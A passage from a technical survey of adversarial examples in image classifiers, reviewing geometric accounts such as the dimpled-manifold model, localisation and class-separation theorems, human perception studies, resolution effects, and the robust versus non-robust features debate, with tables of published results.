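Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that high codimension does not make every learning method fragile. Their example has two parallel flat surfaces, one for each class. A method that guarantees correct answers only in balls around its training examples needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example. For d = 20, that is 1,024 times as many. Moving off the surfaces in any direction except across the gap adds the same amount to the squared distance from every example, so the closest example stays the closest.

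The most robust boundary also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated that, for the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the boundary most robust to ℓ∞ changes comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.033 of the inner sphere, compared with 0.15 for the boundary most robust to ℓ2 changes.

Melamed and colleagues extended the linear argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The training data must lie in a flat subspace but can have any distribution within it. As in the linear case, training leaves the weight components perpendicular to the subspace at their random starting values. If half the units are active for an input and nearly all directions lead off the subspace, the slope of the output in those directions is at least about 0.5.

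They also prove that a change perpendicular to the subspace can reverse the network's answer, and that the same direction works for many inputs. The conditions are restrictive for real pictures, since with 3,072 coordinates the theorem covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the other class, the theorem guarantees a change about 45 times as long as the size of the network's output, which can easily exceed the length of the input. The theorem is more informative about how vulnerability scales with dimension than about any particular CIFAR-10 network. As in the linear example, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make the network more robust.

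### The dimpled-manifold account

For curved surfaces, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the decision boundary ends up almost parallel to the surface the images lie on. If that surface were a horizontal sheet, a boundary that crossed it vertically would have to wind between the classes. A network can more easily learn a boundary that stays close to the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

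An attacker then needs only a short vertical move to cross the boundary, and this move does not bring the image closer to real images of the other class. That would explain why most adversarial changes look nothing like the class they produce. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so vertical attacks need to be longer. The shortest attack then moves farther along the sheet and looks more like the target class.

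In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues describe two phases of training, in which the decision boundary first moves close to the surface and then forms dimples. As they expected, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test pictures to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling.

They also tested the account on artificial data with a known 128-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. For each attack, they divided the length of the whole change by the length of its component along the surface. A random change would give a ratio of about 4.9. On two curved surfaces the ratios were 33 and 18, so the attacks were almost perpendicular to the surface. On a flat surface the ratio was 1.0001, so the attacks stayed almost entirely within it.

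The flat result seems to conflict with the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, but the gap between the classes may explain the difference. The two classes touched in this experiment, so the network needed a steep slope along the surface to separate them. This slope could have been much larger than the one left over from the random starting weights.

Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface for real pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example when the attack could move in any direction, only off the approximate surface, or only along it. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the distance expected along a randomly oriented flat surface of the same dimension if the attacked network is nearly linear.

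| Dataset | Any direction | Off the surface | Along the surface | Along a random surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

Attacks along the surface had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones. But restricting an attack to any small set of directions would lengthen it. Only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive along the image surface than along a random one, and the difference was modest. The MNIST network was about twice as sensitive along the image surface as along a random one. So the experiment shows that off-surface directions are enough for an attack, but it is weak evidence that networks are especially fragile in those directions.

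The approximate surface was also far from the pictures. The autoencoder's copy of a CIFAR-10 picture was on average 7.88 from the original, about 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack. The mean squared error in the same appendix implies a distance of only about 0.55, which is still longer than the attack. The directions along the surface at the copy may therefore differ from those in which real pictures vary near the original.

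Even so, the results suggest a possible defence. If a CIFAR-10 network ignored every change off the approximate surface, the average distance to an adversarial example would rise from 0.30 to 1.87, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Shamir and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to define the surface precisely enough to make a network ignore all such changes. They also leave transferability unexplained, but hope the shared shape of the image surface will help explain it.

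### Adversarial examples on the surface

Salvatore and colleagues argue that leaving the surface cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the surface in 2019. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz's group found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface, and treated those on it as generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new data. The same network can therefore have both kinds, and protecting it against off-surface changes would leave the on-surface ones.

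The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the inner of their two spheres are clear examples of on-surface errors, because the surface is known exactly. But each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off the surface at each point. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can occur on the surface, but not how common they are when nearly all directions lead off it.

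Diffusion models can produce adversarial pictures that look natural. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures between two classes. These pictures fooled an ImageNet network, and in plots of image features they formed clusters between the two classes. This suggests that a picture can fool a network without containing unnatural noise. But because the method creates new pictures instead of making small changes to existing ones, it does not measure how much of an ordinary attack lies along the surface.

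Salvatore and colleagues propose that the important dimension is that of the region a network assigns to a class, not that of the data. They started from pictures of random noise and changed each one until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. They then measured the effective number of directions in which the resulting pictures varied:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

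with one variance for each principal direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network the result was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. For the most robust networks it was about 250. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower number.

This number measures how evenly the variance is spread, not the dimension of a surface. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 90% for one picture, it is also above 90% for all pictures close enough to that one, in all 3,072 directions. The method may also produce part of the correlation with robustness. The pictures start as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. A fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, so its final pictures are still mostly noise. A robust network needs larger changes, which can give the pictures more structure.

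The off-surface explanation also implies that adversarial changes should consist mainly of fine detail, because photographs vary least in fine detail, so training should constrain a classifier least there. Many adversarial changes do look like random noise, but Shamir and colleagues attribute part of this to the ℓ∞ norm. Common ℓ∞ attacks change nearly every pixel by the same amount, even pixels that barely affect the answer. The ℓ2 attacks in their paper instead follow the outline of the object. A noisy appearance is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile mainly in fine detail.

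### Local dependence without a low dimension

Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, model images as Markov random fields. In this model, each pixel depends strongly on those near it, but distant parts of a picture are independent once the pixels between them are known. This does not require images to lie near a low-dimensional surface.

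One study plotted pairs of pixel values from 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Neighbouring pixels lay close to a diagonal line, as the manifold hypothesis would suggest, while distant pixels were widely scattered. When the study kept only pictures in which one particular pixel was close to its median value, that pixel's neighbour appeared almost independent of another pixel only four columns away. These plots support the idea that dependence is local, but plots of pixel pairs cannot show every kind of long-range structure, such as contours that extend across many patches.

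Local dependence could also explain why networks can learn from images at all, a fact that is one of the main arguments for the manifold hypothesis. For a general smooth density with n coordinates, halving the error of an estimate can take 2^(n+2) times as much data. Vandermeulen and colleagues prove that in a Markov random field n can be replaced by r, the size of the largest group of pixels that all depend directly on each other. If that group is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, r = 9 and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. With n = 3,072 and no such structure, it takes about 10⁹²⁵ times as much.

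The two descriptions are compatible, and Vandermeulen and colleagues present theirs as an addition to the manifold hypothesis. Small patches may lie near low-dimensional surfaces while whole pictures have many dimensions, because different patches can vary separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has room for 100 non-overlapping patches of 3 by 3 pixels. If each patch could vary in four ways independently of the others, such as in the angle, position, brightness and contrast of an edge, the picture would have 400 dimensions. Dependence between patches would lower this number.

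Full independence between distant regions is unlikely, however, because log-probabilities would then vary far less between pictures than Guth and colleagues found.

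## How tightly image classes cluster and how far apart they lie

Photographs can fill a tiny share of pixel space without lying near a low-dimensional surface. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of coordinates. They also gave a condition that guarantees a robust classifier exists. This condition requires the classes to lie far enough apart.

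### A robust classifier implies localisation

The theorem rescales the data so that every input lies in a ball of radius 1, and it assumes that no change within the ℓ2 budget ε can take an input out of that ball. Suppose some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ. Then for at least one class, a set S holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has

volume of S ≤ C exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region A that the classifier assigns to that class.

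S is the set of points in A that are more than ε from its boundary. Inputs of the class that lie in S keep the correct label under every change up to ε, while the rest are already misclassified or can be given another label by such a change. Adversarial risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class has no more than δ of its probability outside S.

The volume bound comes from adding a ball of radius ε back to S, which gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of the combined set's volume is at least the sum of the nth roots of the two volumes. The small ball has at least ε^n times the volume of A, because A lies in the unit ball. So

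(volume of S)^(1/n) ≤ (1 − ε) × (volume of A)^(1/n),

and (1 − ε)^n is at most exp(−nε).

The theorem's "exponentially small" condition is weaker than it sounds. The smallest ball that contains every possible CIFAR-10 picture has radius 27.7, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes ε = 0.018 after rescaling. S can then have at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume of A, but in 3,072 dimensions, shrinking A by just 1.8% in every direction leaves about that fraction of its volume.

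Much of the theorem's conclusion already follows from the assumption about the edge of the ball, which confines every class to a ball of radius 1 − ε, with a volume at most exp(−nε) times that of the unit ball. The theorem gives more information only when A is much smaller than the unit ball. Pal and colleagues point out that if 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, and its region A is the entire ball.

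### Separation makes a robust classifier possible

Two classes could occupy the same small set, so localisation alone does not guarantee robustness. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. Each class must have a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then achieve an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ by giving each class's label to all points within ε of that class's set, except those also within ε of another class's set.

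The proof uses only the distances between the sets, not their volumes. In one of the paper's examples, one class is not localised at all. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the attacker's budget is a distance along its surface. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A half-space separates them perfectly. In 100 dimensions, the second class stays almost entirely safe until the budget approaches a quarter of the way round the sphere. This class has concentration of measure, but the classifier makes no errors on it, so its members need not be near an error. By contrast, a budget of 0.05 makes half of the first class vulnerable.

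A different proof cannot replace 2ε with ε in general, although Pal and colleagues hoped one might, because the pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues shows that no classifier can be robustly correct on two inputs of different classes that are 1.5ε apart.

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data near several flat, low-dimensional surfaces, one per class. It finds a few training pictures whose combination nearly reproduces the input, and takes the majority label among the training pictures that determine the solution. Its answer provably stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, and this polyhedron can extend much farther in some directions than in others. On MNIST, the classifier was about 97% accurate. Attacks confined to these polyhedra reduced a classifier protected by randomised smoothing to below chance at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, with each digit scaled to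 length 1. The comparison favours the new method, because the attacks stayed where its guarantee holds. For CIFAR-10, they first had to convert the pictures into a neural network's internal features, and they left open whether an attacker could fool that network.

### Small changes that sway people

Pal and colleagues conclude that photographs must be localised because people classify them accurately and seem very robust to small ℓ2 changes. But the theorem requires robustness to every change up to a given size, and people's resistance to random noise or to attacks on ordinary networks does not show that they have it.

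Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed changes to fool ten networks at once. They blurred some of the networks' input to imitate the eye, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 of 255 steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than when the same change was added upside down, so a disturbance alone does not explain the effect. When neither answer was right, people favoured the one the change was designed to suggest. With unlimited time, they generally still saw the original class.

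Other researchers doubted that people and networks respond to adversarial images in the same way. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found weak agreement between the two, which fell to near chance when they controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answer options.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) then tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, without a time limit. People saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they chose the version that the networks scored higher for that class about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. This is good evidence that people can pick up the same signals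 as networks, but it does not show that people are vulnerable in the theorem's sense. Someone who finds one picture of a truck slightly more cat-like than another will still call both trucks.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects when they used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. They limited the ℓ2 length to 30, while two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of that length do not affect what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary network had very little effect. Changes designed with an adversarially trained network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the change aimed at one of eight other categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The pictures appeared for 200 milliseconds,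 but viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave much the same results for untargeted changes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a related method that steers individual people's answers and worked best between pairs such as crab and insect.

These changes may have altered the true class instead of fooling people. *L-WISE* (2024), a method for teaching people to recognise categories, uses similar changes to strengthen the correct category, and in one of its pictures such a change created what looks like a whole extra antelope. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of only 19. A classifier that still answered "goldfinch" would be wrong. So a budget of 30 is too large for the argument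 from human vision, whether the changes fooled people or altered the true class.

The argument still works at smaller budgets, but it implies little. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, changes had to reach a length of about 9 before people chose the intended category 10% of the time. If people resisted every change up to that length, ε would be 0.046, because the smallest ball that contains all ImageNet pictures of this size has radius 194. The theorem would imply only that most of some class fits into the volume left after shrinking its region by 4.6% in every direction.

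### Distances between pictures of different classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart classes lie in four image collections by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each collection. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with its categories merged into a few broad ones.

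| Collection | From test to training pictures | Between training pictures | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three of the 73,257 examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

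Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to changes up to r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each whole class and chooses the nearest. Moving an input by less than r cannot bring another class closer than its own. In all four collections, half the smallest distance between classes exceeds the largest change usually allowed, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on the recorded pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures of real networks to training. The most robust methods they tested did much better on training pictures than on new ones, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap.

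But separation in a sample does not imply separation in the distribution. As with the search for close pairs by Bhagoji and colleagues, classes with exactly the same Gaussian distribution can pass this test. If 50,000 points from an isotropic Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.25 had ten labels at random, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 0.96 apart in ℓ∞, farther than in any row of the table. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

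Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the datasets and not the underlying distribution. They argue that even if the classes come close somewhere, close pictures must be too rare to appear in the test sets. But close points from different classes are also too rare to appear in samples from the randomly labelled Gaussian. Their result also requires the distance to each whole class, which can't be measured from a finite training set. Pal and colleagues applied their theorem to the CIFAR-10 test pictures and likewise warned that the result holds only for that finite set.

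Tramèr and colleagues give more direct evidence that classes lie closer together than distances between sampled images indicate. They took 100 MNIST digits and searched for the smallest change that would turn each into a different digit. Their automated method compared each digit with slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the automated method succeeded for 21% of digits, and editing by hand raised this to 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

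Some MNIST digits therefore have a recognisable digit of another class within a distance of 0.3, although the closest two training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. Requiring robustness to changes of up to 0.4 can even be harmful. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that distance, and it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, because it was guaranteed to keep the original label even when the edits had changed the label people gave.

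These digits do not prove that the distributions overlap, because people might never write digits like them. But a sample can lack recognisable images of one class that lie close to another class. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that CIFAR-10 has the same problem at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

### The volume of a class at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised image classes are, using the same pictures at several resolutions. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

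For each class, they found the smallest box around its pictures with sides along the principal directions. The localisation rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The space of all pictures is a cube with sides of 1. At a rate of 0.80, the box has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45, and at a rate of 2.91, the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.054.

| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 pixels | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
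|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

Rates this high make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative at realistic budgets, as do the densities that Guth and colleagues estimated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that localisation undermines the concentration theorems in general, but an isotropic Gaussian with σ = 0.1 is a counterexample. Most of its samples lie in a ball with radius close to 0.1√n and volume about (2πe × 0.01)^(n/2). This gives a localisation rate of about 0.88, higher than that of the average VegSeed class at the lowest resolution. (The box method is looser, and gives a rate of about 0.9 when σ = 0.05.) The Gaussian still has concentration of measure, so if a classifier gets 1% of samples wrong, 99% of all samples lie within 0.47 of an error. The half-spaces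 that Prescott and colleagues found are much better evidence that image collections lack concentration of measure.

The rise in λ with resolution also has simpler explanations than classes becoming more distinct. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a sharper picture, so most of the added directions have little variance. In the extreme case, enlarging pictures by repeating each pixel adds no information, but the set of enlarged pictures has zero volume. For Gaussian pictures with a fixed pixel variance and a wave variance that falls as 1/k³, the rate rises by about 0.55 between 32 and 96 pixels a side. This calculation and the next are not from the paper.

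Limited sampling also adds to the rise in λ between the two resolutions. A 96 × 96 colour picture has 27,648 coordinates, and a box has no volume unless there are more pictures than coordinates. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Even with 30,000 independent samples, some principal directions would look much narrower than they are. For Gaussian data, this would add about another 0.36 to the rise. Smoothness and sampling together would account for about 0.9 of the rise, which was 2.1 for VegSeed and 1.45 for Food-30. Altered copies of a few hundred photographs are far from independent, so the real error could be larger.

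The full datasets became more localised almost as quickly as the individual classes did. Most of this increase in localisation is therefore common to all the images, and we can infer little from it about how far apart the classes lie.

### Vulnerability and resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also trained 192 networks on pictures between 64 and 400 pixels a side. Each network had one of four designs and used either no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset and resolution.

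| Dataset | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 31.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 23-fold |

By this measure, networks become much more vulnerable as resolution rises. The pattern also holds at other success rates and when the attacker must produce a particular wrong label. On Food-30, targeted attacks needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at the lowest resolution and 2.6 times at the highest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change should shrink towards zero, as a proportion of the untargeted change, as n grows. However, the proof is useful only if class densities stay bounded as n grows, and the localisation they measured conflicts with that condition.

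The total ℓ2 distance can give the opposite result. It equals √(n × mean squared change), and going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of pixels, and so n, by 39. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust network on Food-30, the distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. It rose for all 12 Food-30 networks based on ResNet-50, MobileNet or EfficientNet, but on ResynthDB it fell for seven of the 12. These distances are not in the paper but can be calculated from its figures.

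"More vulnerable" here therefore means that the attack can be fainter at each pixel. For the Food-30 network, the typical change per colour value fell from 4.5 to 1.9 of 255 steps. This is a sensible measure of whether people would notice the attack, but the same network became harder to fool when the attacker's total change was limited to a fixed ℓ2 norm.

The reductions in the table lie between two simple cases. If a higher resolution only repeated the same pixels, as in Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, the mean squared change needed would stay the same and the ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold. If the ℓ2 distance stayed the same, as it would for an isotropic Gaussian with a fixed σ and error rate, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. The networks therefore lose robustness per pixel, but less than the isotropic model predicts.

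Higher resolution does not have to cause this loss. A classifier for 256-pixel pictures could first average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and then use a classifier trained on 64-pixel pictures made the same way. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would be at least as hard to fool, by that measure, as the 64-pixel one. On Food-30, the best 64-pixel network withstood nearly four times the mean squared change that the best 256-pixel network did, though accuracy on unaltered pictures was typically lower at low resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The averaging argument suggests that it comes from the networks, and in particular from their use of fine detail that a smaller picture does not contain.

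## Predictive patterns in images that people do not use

A network may rely on fine detail because that detail helps it classify new photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute much adversarial vulnerability to patterns that predict the labels of ordinary pictures but that a small change can reverse (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). If they are right, a network that is easily fooled has still learned real patterns in its data. A robust classifier can still exist, because it could use other patterns instead.

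### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define

usefulness = E[y f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min y f(x + δ)],

where E is the average over the data and the minimum covers every change δ within the budget. A feature is useful if its usefulness is above zero, and robust if its robust usefulness is too. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered pictures, but an attacker can make it point the other way.

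The task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, has both kinds of feature. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.79 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11. The average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under the same budget. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on unperturbed inputs, so it favours the average.

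### A dataset with only robust features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to do this indirectly:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture x and record its representation, the numbers in the network's last layer before the answer.
2. Take another training picture at random, and change it until its representation nearly matches that of x.
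3. Give the result the label of x.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

Patterns that the robust network does not use come from the randomly chosen picture, so they are unrelated to the new label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with representations from an ordinary network.

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged test pictures | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
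|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness if the data change. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that this contradicts any claim that a standard ingredient of training makes networks fragile on every dataset. But the experiment needed an adversarially trained network to produce the new pictures, so it does not show how to obtain robustness without one.

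The robustness is also limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. They also report an example with 12.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, half the usual budget.

### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the pictures look unchanged and every label looks wrong. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they used the class after the correct one on the list. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

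| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(For Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes here, the budget was 3.)

The result for shifted labels is more surprising, because every visible pattern in that training set points to the wrong class. A network that learned only visible patterns would misclassify nearly every test picture. The 43.7% accuracy means the small changes carried information about the real classes. Another network could not have learned this from changes that exploited only one network's random starting weights, as in the earlier example of data on a plane.

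The result with random labels may have a simpler explanation. An attack can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and a new network can learn from this leakage. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, where chance is 10%, but only 6.8% with the shifted labels. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels but apparently none of the 43.7% with shifted labels.

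Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial changes to the pictures. Wallace trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. It could do so because the wrong answers contain information about what the first network had learned.

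Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network in Wallace's experiment is also learning features. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new one can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs. Wallace's labels depend on what is visible in the pictures. In the experiment with shifted labels, the labels follow a fixed rule that contradicts what is visible, so only the small changes to the pictures can teach the correct classes.

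The account would have failed if networks trained on standard attacks with shifted labels had scored near zero on the original test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful non-robust features are also common in medical images. However, *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on those images.

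### Two Gaussian classes and two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the idea with two Gaussian classes that have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It measures changes relative to the spread of the data in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), so a small change counts as large in directions where the data vary little. The attacker's limit is set in ℓ2 distance, which weights all directions equally, and non-robust features come from this mismatch between the two distances.

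Suppose μ = (2, 0.3), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The second direction separates the classes better, because 0.3 is three standard deviations there, while 2 is only two standard deviations in the first. The best classifier gives the directions weights of 2 and 30 and has 99.98% accuracy. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm reduces this to 29%. A classifier that uses only the first direction has 97.7% accuracy, and 93.3% under an attack with the same limit.

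Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, an attack adds least to the loss when the variance is equal in all directions. They also proved that, for small enough budgets, adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ = 0.1, the variances in the example change from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.14. The weight on the fragile direction is then only 1.3 times the other, instead of 15 times.

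Photographs have the unequal variances that this illustration needs, because of their power-law spectrum. But the classes must also differ along the low-variance directions by more than the small spread there, and the spectrum does not guarantee that. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, checked this for the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. For a linear feature w·x with standard deviation s,

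robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖w‖\*/s,

where ‖w‖\* is again the most that a change of size 1 can move w·x. Principal directions with finer detail were less robust, but they were also less useful, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh obtained such a feature by adding up many weak ones, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

The Gaussian model also leaves out any structure that covariance does not capture, such as edges, clusters of strong filter responses and the non-linear features that networks can build from them. It shows how fragile features can arise but does not identify the fragile features in photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because our vision is not sharp enough, or because we cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

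Goh also found a flaw in the definition, which can count a feature as useful and non-robust even when its fragile part predicts nothing. For example, a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9 can be added to a useless one that depends on a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, but a change of 0.05 along that direction shifts it by 3.5. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but note that such mixtures could not produce their result with shifted labels, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would link the useful part to the wrong class.

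### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one image classifier can fool others. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the altered pictures with shifted labels, then trained networks of five designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just five designs, and speech recognisers need separate tests.

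Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) built attacks that do not transfer between networks. The method changes a picture so that one network assigns it to the target class while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | After training on the attacked pictures: accuracy for correct labels | Accuracy for shifted labels |
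|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

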